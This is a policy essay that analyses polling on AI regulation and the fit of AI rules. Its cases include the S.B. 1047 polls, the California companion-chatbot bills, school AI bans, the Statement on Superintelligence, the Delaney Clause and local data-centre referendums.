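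The shares supporting heavy regulation and a pause add up to 137%, so at least 37% of the sample must have backed both. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) used a separate scale for each approach, from strong support to strong opposition, so respondents could support both. The policies also overlap. A law that forbids a company to start training its next model until the last one has passed a set of tests is heavy regulation and also a pause for that company.

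Other pairs of answers are harder to reconcile. "Regulation like software" drew more support than the pause, so roughly two thirds or more must have approved of it, and about three quarters wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals. Governments require years of trials before a drug goes on sale but almost nothing before most software is released. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development. That group must have been small, and some people will say yes to most things that sound reasonable. Still, these inconsistencies are a good reason not to treat any one of the percentages as a mandate.

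The Future of Life Institute's pause and the AI Policy Institute's ban are nearly the same measure, since both would halt development until someone proves it is safe. Support was 64% when people rated the measure by itself, 63% when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% when the alternative was standards. The samples and wordings differ, so the match between the first two figures is partly coincidence. But it suggests that people who rate a pause by itself compare it with the present situation, which many of them see as having no rules.

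The report contains a second 64%, easily confused with the first, which is the share who thought that superhuman AI should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or should never exist. Of all adults, 30% said never, which leaves about 34% for waiting. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. In October 2026 Bryson Gillette again found that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

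Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew by asking which of 16 things AI can already do. People with the lowest scores were the least likely to want superhuman AI withheld until it is safe or forever: 49% did, against 72% of those with the highest scores. This counts against the idea that ignorance makes people want a ban. But the answers on how to regulate AI give some support to the idea that simple demands appeal to people who know less. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for the lowest scorers, people without a degree and people on low incomes. The highest scorers most favoured regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, and the pause was not in their top three.

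Self-rated knowledge gives the opposite result. Of those who called themselves advanced or expert, 46% would support unrestricted development. The self-ratings can therefore be used to argue that informed people are more relaxed about AI, and the test scores to argue that they are more worried.

The best recent result for a pause comes from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The 68% is the share of voters who approve of that bill, and the AI Policy Institute's results give strong reason to expect a lower share if voters could choose mandatory standards instead.

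### Pace, workers and human control

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which unlike the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute are not seeking stricter rules, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. They used a panel that NORC recruits at random rather than through open sign-up. Of those polled, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

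In this poll, 80% of respondents worried about human control of AI, the main concern of specialists, and 80% worried about jobs, usually seen as the public's concern. At least 60% must therefore have worried about both, though the poll doesn't show how they would divide their effort between the two. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, and a law on evaluating frontier models would not help him much.

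Other pollsters have found the same wish to slow down:

- The title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, goes on to say that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.
- Eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports.
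- Transformer ran its own poll for "2028: The AI Election", its series of December 2026, under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown".

"Slow down" is a simple demand, but it doesn't specify a method. A compute threshold, a compulsory test and a refusal to connect new data centres to the grid would each slow some part of AI development. Legislators can learn from polls of this kind which direction the public favours, but almost nothing about which law to write.

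Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 and made them choose between stricter AI rules that might hand China the lead and looser rules that might not. A majority still chose the stricter rules, as in a similar survey in March 2025, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted America to keep its lead.

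Opinion is less settled on who should regulate AI, and the Fox News poll found little agreement. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national regulators a very close second, though people with the lowest knowledge scores chose technology companies first. The overall preference is fairly technocratic, which is in some tension with Lavertu's finding that Congress gives agencies less discretion on the issues the public cares about most.

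AI as a whole was still a minor issue for most voters in autumn 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. The poll's sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from election day in which 42% of registered voters called limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue to them. The first poll ranked issues and the second rated a single issue, so the results can't be compared directly. But a member of Congress reading both would probably conclude that voters were more likely to notice a vote on data centres than a vote on testing models.

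### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment avoids some of the problems of asking about one policy at a time. Researchers create policies by combining features at random, show people two of them and ask which they prefer. Because the combinations are random, a feature that keeps appearing in the preferred policies must itself be making people prefer them.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their invented policies had three features, with two versions of each:

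- the aim: promoting innovation or ensuring safety
- the regulator: government or the technology firms themselves
- the level: national or international

People compared eight possible policies for AI at work, in policing and in warfare, each time after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks. They also rated each policy from 1 to 7.

Policies that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than policies that aimed at innovation. One policy in each pair has to win, so the two rates average 50%, which puts them at about 56% and 44%. A direct contest between safety and innovation would be less close. If each policy in a pair got its aim independently, half the pairs had the same aim on both sides, and in those pairs the aim could not affect the result. Calling the rate at which safety won the other half *w*:

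- 0.56 = ½ × 0.50 + ½ × *w*
- *w* = 0.62

Who regulated and whether the rules were national or international mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred regulation by government to regulation by the firms, and international rules to national ones, by roughly three points each.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred firms to regulate themselves. Being on the left or right made no difference to people's choices, which is consistent with the small gaps between Republicans and Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

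Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, defined as people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. Elites leaned towards safety too, but less strongly, and they were more supportive of government regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg describe this comparison as exploratory. Most people who write technical proposals would count as elites by this definition, so if the result holds up, involving the wider public would add pressure for safety as a goal but perhaps slightly weaken the insistence that governments enforce it.

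The experiment covered purposes and authorities for uses of AI. It did not compare compute thresholds with bans or ask about frontier models. The same method could test the premise about simple demands quite directly, by varying the five items of a precise rule. Some invented policies would cover "all powerful AI", and others would cover models above a stated amount of computation. Some would name the test and the office that judges it, and others would leave both blank. The consequence of failing could range from a public warning to a permanent ban. If respondents chose the precise versions more often, that would weaken one argument against mass politics. If precision made no difference, legislators could fill in the details without losing support.

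### Two polls on one California bill

Polling on S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill on frontier models, shows how much the description of a technical bill can affect public support for it. Two online polls of about a thousand likely California voters each, taken five weeks apart, gave opposite results.

Bold Decision's poll for the Chamber of Commerce found 28% in support of the bill and 46% opposed. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full questions. Just before asking about the bill, the pollsters told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry.

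Critics had also objected to earlier surveys by the AI Policy Institute that found wide support for the bill. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, therefore wrote a new set of questions together with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University who opposed the bill. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, 62% then supported it and 25% opposed it. The two questions described what might as well have been different laws:

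| | Chamber of Commerce poll | Joint poll |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9–12 August 2024 | 13–14 September 2024 |
| Who is covered | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| What they must do | Carry out the orders of "state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, undergo audits, certify compliance |
| What happens otherwise | Fines of possibly tens of millions of dollars | Civil action by the Attorney General |
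| Argument for | None | AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Argument against | Companies, investment and jobs may leave | Power may concentrate and open-source AI may suffer |
| Support | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 25% |

Opponents led by 18 points in August and supporters by 37 in September, a swing of 55 points. Some of the swing may reflect five weeks of news, but most of it must come from the wording. The Chamber's wording was plainly worse, since it gave people only reasons to object. The joint wording wasn't neutral either. Ball's objection was about open-source AI and the concentration of power, which are an expert critic's concerns. Voters may well find job losses a more persuasive objection, and a fair question could have included them.

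The joint poll is also the better evidence that support was soft, because the same people answered further questions. After considering more arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the institute then told them who was on each side, with names such as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Agreeing with a bill's supporters is slightly different from supporting the bill, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. But a real campaign would give voters arguments and endorsements from both sides, so the 15-point lead is probably the best guide to where the bill would have started in one.

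The polls also differed on which government should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. When Colson and Ball added the condition that Congress had done nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave the matter to Washington.

Neither question in the most carefully balanced poll on the large-model bill mentioned a compute threshold, the technical criterion that would decide which models counted as large.

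### How firm these opinions are

Public opinion on AI rules seems most stable when people can picture the rule. In University of Maryland surveys, 83% of voters supported requiring labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in 2024, and 80% did in a later survey. Support for a proposed ban on deepfakes in political campaigns was similarly stable. An earlier Maryland survey, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found large majorities of both parties in favour of seven proposals on deepfakes and on AI decisions that could cause harm. People can easily imagine a label on a video, so a hostile description would be less likely to change what they think they are voting for. Someone who has never heard of a safety audit has to rely on the pollster's description of it.

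Supporters of technical bills can therefore rely on the public to prefer some regulation to none, in nearly any wording and even if it means falling behind China, but not to defend a particular bill against a well-funded opponent who describes it differently. A simple demand, whatever its merits, is harder to recast as something else. Opponents of a pause would struggle to convince people that it is anything other than a pause, though they can still call it foolish.

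Preferences between bans and standards could also change. In a discussion of polling published by the magazine The Argument, one participant says that before the constitutional right to abortion ended in 2022, polls found the idea of ending it unpopular but didn't show how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. Voters currently oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but they support one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI so far. If that pattern spreads as AI reaches more jobs, more people may choose a ban even when offered standards.

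## Blunt rules that cover too much or too little

If more voters come to prefer bans, a lot will depend on how well each ban matches the harm it is meant to prevent. A blunt rule covers things it shouldn't, misses things it should cover, or both. Suppose a town has 100 dogs, 10 of them dangerous, and the council bans a breed that accounts for 20 dogs, 4 of them dangerous. The ban covers 16 harmless dogs and misses 6 dangerous ones. Lawyers call the first error over-inclusion and the second under-inclusion.

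Bluntness is different from strictness. If the council required muzzles for the breed instead of banning it, the rule would be milder but would still misclassify the same 22 dogs. A law against making sexual images of children is extremely strict but hardly blunt.

### Two California bills on companion chatbots

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed one bill about companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064. Companion chatbots are AI systems that keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. Lawsuits had alleged that chatbots contributed to the suicides of two boys, Adam Raine, aged 16, and Sewell Setzer, aged 14. Both bills had passed easily, with final state Assembly votes of 59 to 1 for SB 243 and 60 to 8 for AB 1064.

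AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. According to the full text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), these included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, and engaging in sexual exchanges. The state's Attorney General could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and families could have sued for punitive damages.

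The word "capable" made the bill much broader than its list of harms suggests. Most safety laws penalise a company for what its product does, or for carelessness in making it, but this one covered what the product could do. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even a good one will occasionally produce a bad reply. If a chatbot does so once in every million conversations, and Californian teenagers have ten million conversations with it a month, its developer can foresee about ten bad replies a month. Read literally, the bill would require the developer to shut out every minor, including those who only want help with algebra.

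The fifth behaviour on the list, putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, was harder still to rule out. The industry coalition opposing the bill asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. Critics also complained that the clause would make companies and regulators the judges of what is factual, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

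In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom objected that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools. He was right about the risk, but a ban was not the only possible result. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that did all three of these things: remembered earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and sustained a dialogue on personal matters. A company could have offered teenagers a version without one of these features, such as a homework helper with no memory. Companies would have chosen between redesigning their products and locking minors out based on what each option cost, and the penalties made locking them out tempting.

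SB 243 has the opposite fault. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires every operator of a companion chatbot to maintain a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Most of the extra protections for children applied only where the operator "knows" that a user is a minor:

- telling the child that the chatbot is an AI
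- reminding the child at least every three hours to take a break
- taking reasonable measures against sexual images, and against directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct

A 14-year-old who gave a false birth date would therefore have received none of these. The measure on sexual content also covered less than Newsom's veto message implied. The message described SB 243 as preventing "sexually explicit material" in general, but on its face the text did not cover written romantic or erotic role-play, which was a central part of the Setzer case.

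### Why child-safety groups left SB 243

Several of the bill's early supporters abandoned it in September 2025, after a round of amendments. In Tech Oversight California's *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), a letter to the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, the advocacy group gave four reasons:

1. The protections were weaker, and depended on "actual knowledge" of a child's age, which operators could easily avoid having.
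2. New exemptions covered video games and smart speakers.
3. Independent audits had disappeared.
4. Reporting would not begin until July 2027.

The other three complaints are valid, but the second was overstated, at least as a criticism of the final text. That text exempts a video game chatbot only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or sex. It exempts a smart speaker only if the device doesn't sustain a relationship with the user.

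According to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025), Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, also withdrew its support, as did the California branch of the national pediatricians' association. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which led the opposition to AB 1064, moved toward support, and CalMatters (2025) quoted its approval of a bill that avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products". TechNet, another industry group, remained opposed.

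Neither fault fits the theory that mass politics makes rules blunt. The bill that covered too much came from the chair of the relevant committee, working with a specialist advocacy group, and its scope had already narrowed considerably in the Senate. The bill that covered too little reached its final form through lobbying in the last weeks of the session.

### The OpenAI and Common Sense Media ballot measure

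After the veto, Common Sense Media turned to the voters. In California, campaigners can put a proposed law or constitutional amendment on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, and in October 2025 the group filed a measure with new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. OpenAI then filed a rival measure that, according to CalMatters (2026), largely reflected existing law. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win.

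On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and provide parental controls. It would also have banned both advertising aimed at children and chatbots that simulate romance with them. The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot.

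Other child-safety groups attacked the deal. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two of them warned lawmakers that the measure defined the harms it covered so narrowly that it could shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, one of the two groups, added that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had passed it, so they could not correct it in a year or two as new dangers appeared. He was also puzzled by the tactics, because he said advocates usually open with a demand that some people find too strong and then use it to bargain in the legislature.

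The sponsors gave up the ballot campaign. By 12 February, two groups that opposed it, Encode AI and Fairplay, had welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead, but in March a wider coalition was still asking the company to withdraw the measure fully. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes a new bill by Padilla as building on the abandoned initiative. OpenAI supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

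The new law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, corrects the main fault in each of the 2025 bills. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children, whereas AB 1064 required chatbots to be incapable of six. They must also either determine a user's age or treat everyone as a child, so they can no longer use ignorance of a user's age as an excuse. Industry lawyers helped fix a smaller fault in an early draft, which defined "child" but gave operators some duties towards "users". CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) said this would extend a children's law to adults.

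Operators still have some incentive to bar minors altogether, because doing so avoids most of the law's duties. The law also requires less than some accounts suggest. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when a threat is credible and imminent, the law allows an operator to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead.

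The same day, Newsom signed a social media law that requires companies to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16, or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law defined these features so broadly that it amounted to a full ban, which was the fault Newsom had found in AB 1064.

### Generative AI in schools

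In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban distinguishes students only by grade level, covering elementary and middle schools but not high schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

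If the purpose is to stop pupils from handing their thinking over to a machine, both bans cover too much. They treat a 12-year-old who asks for a second explanation of fractions like one who asks for a finished essay. They also cover too little, since a district has little control over what a pupil does at home on a private phone. A rule that allowed explanations and forbade finished work would fit the purpose better, but a teacher with 30 pupils and 30 screens couldn't easily enforce it. Both districts accepted a less precise rule that staff can apply at a glance. New York's line at least allows for the possibility that older students can use the tools with more judgement, and a moratorium is easier to lift than a permanent ban.

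### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand to prohibit superintelligence raises the problem of fit in a more extreme form, because the thing to be prohibited doesn't yet exist. The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories, who ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It should stay in place until two conditions hold:

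1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under that description, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist is not superintelligent, because it does one thing. A general model that beats specialists at many tasks but still makes mistakes that a competent office worker would avoid is probably not superintelligent, though the statement includes no list of tasks or threshold for passing them.

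Other cases are much harder:

- **The next large training run.** A prohibition on development has to take effect before the system exists, when even the developer can't be sure what it will be able to do.
- **Two identical runs.** One company announces that it is pursuing superintelligence, and another says it is building a better office assistant. If the stated aim decides the matter, the first company can escape by changing its press releases.
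- **A large team of copies.** Ten thousand copies of one model, working together, might outperform any human organisation although no single copy would meet the description.
- **AI that improves AI.** A modest model that designs better training methods may do more to bring superintelligence closer than a large one that writes advertisements.

A narrow reading of the prohibition would forbid none of these until somebody had built what it was meant to prevent, while a broad reading could forbid most of the research at the leading companies. The statement doesn't specify which reading applies or who would decide.

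The conditions for lifting the prohibition are just as open to interpretation. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean a vote of a national academy or the absence of prominent dissent. The scientists who know most about the systems often work for the companies that want to build them. Public buy-in could mean a referendum or a poll, and the two surveys on S.B. 1047 showed how much a poll's results can depend on its wording.

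Dean Ball, the policy researcher who helped write the second of those surveys, objected that the statement described no workable way to enforce a prohibition. He also argued that someone would have to do the research needed to prove superintelligence safe, and that whichever government or consortium was allowed to do it would hold a dangerous amount of power.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, answered that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. On his reading, the statement resembles the approval system for medicines, and the comparison is fair in that both put the burden of proof on the developer. But a drug regulator has defined trials and an office that reviews the results, and the statement's supporters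 have not yet supplied either. Draft treaties have tried to fill these gaps with limits on computation.

The statement's vagueness helped it to attract signatories who agree on little else. The danger would come if legislators copied the sentence into law.

### The Delaney Clause

Congress once banned a frightening hazard in one sentence, and the rule lasted long enough to show what happens as the science changes. Under the Delaney Clause of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, no additive counts as safe if tests find that it causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or the size of the risk.

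In 1958 this rule was fairly moderate, because few chemicals had been tested for cancer risk and laboratories generally couldn't find traces much smaller than about one part per million. Over the next 30 years the tests multiplied and the instruments improved until they could measure parts per billion or less. Suppose a jar of sauce contains five parts per billion of a chemical that causes tumours in rats. A laboratory with a detection limit of one part per million, or 1,000 parts per billion, would miss it. A later laboratory would find it, and the sauce would become illegal although neither the recipe nor the law had changed.

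The first large conflict was over saccharin, which the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban in 1977 after rats fed enormous doses developed bladder tumours. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and many consumers protested. Congress suspended the ban within the year and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused the tumours in rats didn't apply to people.

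Officials then tried to make their own exception for tiny risks. The Food and Drug Administration approved two dyes for cosmetics and drugs despite a similar clause covering colourings. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court found the risks trivial but held that the law's wording allowed no exception. Five years later, in *Les v. Reilly*, another appeals court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from making the same exception for pesticides.

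The clause also covered too little. It applied to pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, but not to the same chemical on a fresh tomato, and it did not cover other kinds of harm, such as damage to the nervous system. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food: The Delaney Paradox* (1987), the National Research Council, an advisory body to the government, pointed out that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using an older and more dangerous one. The council recommended a single standard of negligible risk for all food.

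In 1996, 38 years after the clause became law, the Food Quality Protection Act took pesticide residues out of it. The act replaced the ban with a requirement of "reasonable certainty of no harm" and generally added a tenfold safety margin for children. It passed without a dissenting vote. Both sides had something to gain, since industry wanted relief from the court decision and environmental groups wanted better protection for children.

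AB 1064's "foreseeably capable" standard could also have become stricter over time. Researchers keep finding new ways to draw bad behaviour out of chatbots, and each discovery makes another failure foreseeable. A chatbot could become safer every year and still fall further short of the rule. Compute thresholds can become looser as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to build equally capable models.

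### When a blunt rule is worth having

The Delaney Clause still applies to additives and colourings, and its defenders can cite the case of the dye Red No. 3. In January 2025, after a petition by health and consumer groups, the Food and Drug Administration revoked permission to use the dye in food. The agency believed that the way the dye caused cancer in male rats didn't occur in humans, but the clause left it no choice. The petitioners' case was easy to win because the size of the risk didn't matter under the clause. However, the rule still depended on someone bringing the case. The agency had ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same kind of evidence, but allowed it in food for another 35 years.

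In *Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains when a clear rule is worth the work of writing it. In his terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before people act. Courts settle most of the content of a standard, such as a duty not to drive at an excessive speed, afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to determine the right number in advance. Standards take more work to use because every driver has to guess what a court would decide, and every court has to decide afresh. Rules are therefore better for situations that arise often, and standards for those that are rare or vary a great deal.

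A simplified version of the comparison, with a term added for bluntness, needs four quantities:

- *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule.
- *n* is the number of times people or courts apply it.
- *s* is the saving in legal effort each time.
- *e* is the extra harm done each time because the rule fits worse than a standard would.

The rule is worth having when *n* × (*s* − *e*) is greater than *F*. Suppose it costs $2 million more to write (*F*), saves $5,000 per use (*s*) and does $1,000 of extra harm per use (*e*). It pays for itself after 500 uses (*n*). If the extra harm rises to $6,000, each use produces a net loss of $1,000, so the rule never pays for itself.

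Kaplow also noticed that people who call rules blunt are often comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. Rules can be as detailed as their drafters are willing to make them. A rule is blunt because it leaves out distinctions, and lawmakers can restore some of them while keeping a clear, fixed line, as New York did by exempting high schools.

By this reasoning, time limits are a good subject for a rule. By default, SB 1119 limits a child to one hour per session with a companion chatbot and two hours per day, but a parent can change the settings. Some children will lose useful time, and others will come to harm within the hour. Still, the situation arises constantly, a program can apply the limit, and a parent can change a limit that doesn't suit their child.

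Frontier AI is a harder case. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each training run differs from the last, which favours a standard over a fixed rule. But courts decide what a standard requires only after the event, which is little use if the event is a catastrophe. This is the best argument for a fixed line around superintelligence, and it depends on someone being able to say where that line is.

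The claim that clear lines are hard to lobby away gets some support from the final months of SB 1119. The bill changed a good deal between the version that the Assembly committee analysed in July and the law that Newsom signed:

| | Version before the committee | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Default time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours per day | One hour per session, two hours per day |
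| Independent audits | Every year | First by 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years; operators with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Audit reports | All go to the Attorney General | The Attorney General gets a summary, and the full report on request for cause |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Punitive damages no longer listed; emotional harm must be serious |

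The numerical limits stayed the same, while the provisions on audits and lawsuits, which few voters would ever read about, became weaker. Lobbying probably explains part of this. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* relays a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor in the week when an amendment narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke, and nobody has shown that the company asked for that change. The list of forbidden behaviours is an exception to the pattern, since it grew longer over the same months. The limits may also have survived because parents can lift them, which makes them a small burden on companies.

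A rule that is hard to remove by lobbying can also be hard to fix. The Delaney Clause blocked officials who wanted a sensible exception as firmly as it blocked manufacturers, and Bennett objected that a two-thirds requirement would make the ballot measure's mistakes hard to correct. The one-hour limit, by contrast, is in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority of legislators can amend with the governor's signature.

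## Rules aimed at the wrong target

A misdirected rule acts on something other than the source of the risk it is meant to address. Suppose a factory is poisoning a river and the village downstream bans swimming. Even a ban that covered every swimmer and nobody else would leave the river as poisonous as before. The ban works if the villagers wanted to stop their children falling ill, but if they wanted to save the fish, they have regulated the wrong thing, and redrafting the ban won't help.

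People bring different aims to AI policy. Residents near a building site want quiet, clean water and affordable electricity. Workers want to keep their jobs, and parents want chatbots that don't harm their children. Safety specialists mostly want to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or escaping human control. California's SB 1119 serves the parents' aim fairly well, but a company could train an extremely dangerous model without breaking it, provided the model never talked to a child as a companion.

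Critics who say the public wants to regulate the wrong things often judge every rule by whether it would prevent a catastrophe. That is unfair to a town that never claimed its rule would do so. The criticism is fair when someone offers a rule about buildings or jobs as an answer to the risks of frontier models, or when legislators pass such a rule and treat AI policy as settled.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

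Data centres are the best test, because no other demand about AI has won so many votes. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November. Aziz Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, gives a larger figure in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), with voters opposing data centres in 46 of 47 local referendums across some 13 states.

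The two counts cover different periods. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's running tally, adds six measures from earlier in the year, all of which went against data centres, so the industry has lost 46 of 47 votes. The 13 states include Arkansas, which was not due to vote until 1 December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*), so the 47 votes took place in 12 states.

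Huq describes the results as rejections of new construction, which is too simple. The list in Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the 41 results of 3 November more finely:

| What the voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
| Banned them with exceptions, or only above a certain size | 12 |
| Paused them for six months | 3 |
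| Added a condition, such as zoning, a public vote or a financial guarantee | 5 |
| Refused to rezone land, allow a site or uphold the terms of a negotiation | 6 |
| Gave officials non-binding advice against data centres | 9 |
| Turned down a proposed review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Fewer than half of the votes produced a ban or a pause, and more than a fifth bound nobody.

Residents wrote most of these measures. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. Many of them set a limit of 25 megawatts of peak electrical demand, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. An official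 can apply these limits without an expert witness, which is evidence against the idea that a wider public writes vague rules.

Officials were sometimes no more careful. In Hollis, Maine, the town board had drafted a 180-day pause on data centres of at least 25,000 square feet, for a vote on 8 December. On 4 November it lowered the threshold to 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. Roads and parking count towards the total.

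### What residents wanted from the bans

Voters and candidates gave mostly local reasons. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists worries about water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. In PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, a Washington Post reporter who studied the campaigns puts the environment first, followed by energy prices. In a Gallup poll cited in McDowell News' *Data center politics*, half of respondents mentioned environmental concerns. Residents quoted in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) also objected to the secrecy of the deals.

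These lists do not mention losing control of advanced AI. Some voters may have had it in mind, since the AP-NORC poll found wide concern about human control, but the local campaigns did not depend on it.

A town's ban addresses some of its residents' complaints better than others. It prevents the loss of farmland and the noise, which doesn't carry far from the building. It is less certain to protect water, since a neighbouring town may draw on the same aquifer. It helps least with electricity bills, because prices depend largely on demand and spending across a whole grid. If the developer moves ten miles down the road and connects to the same utility, the residents who voted for the ban may pay much the same increase without receiving any of the property tax.

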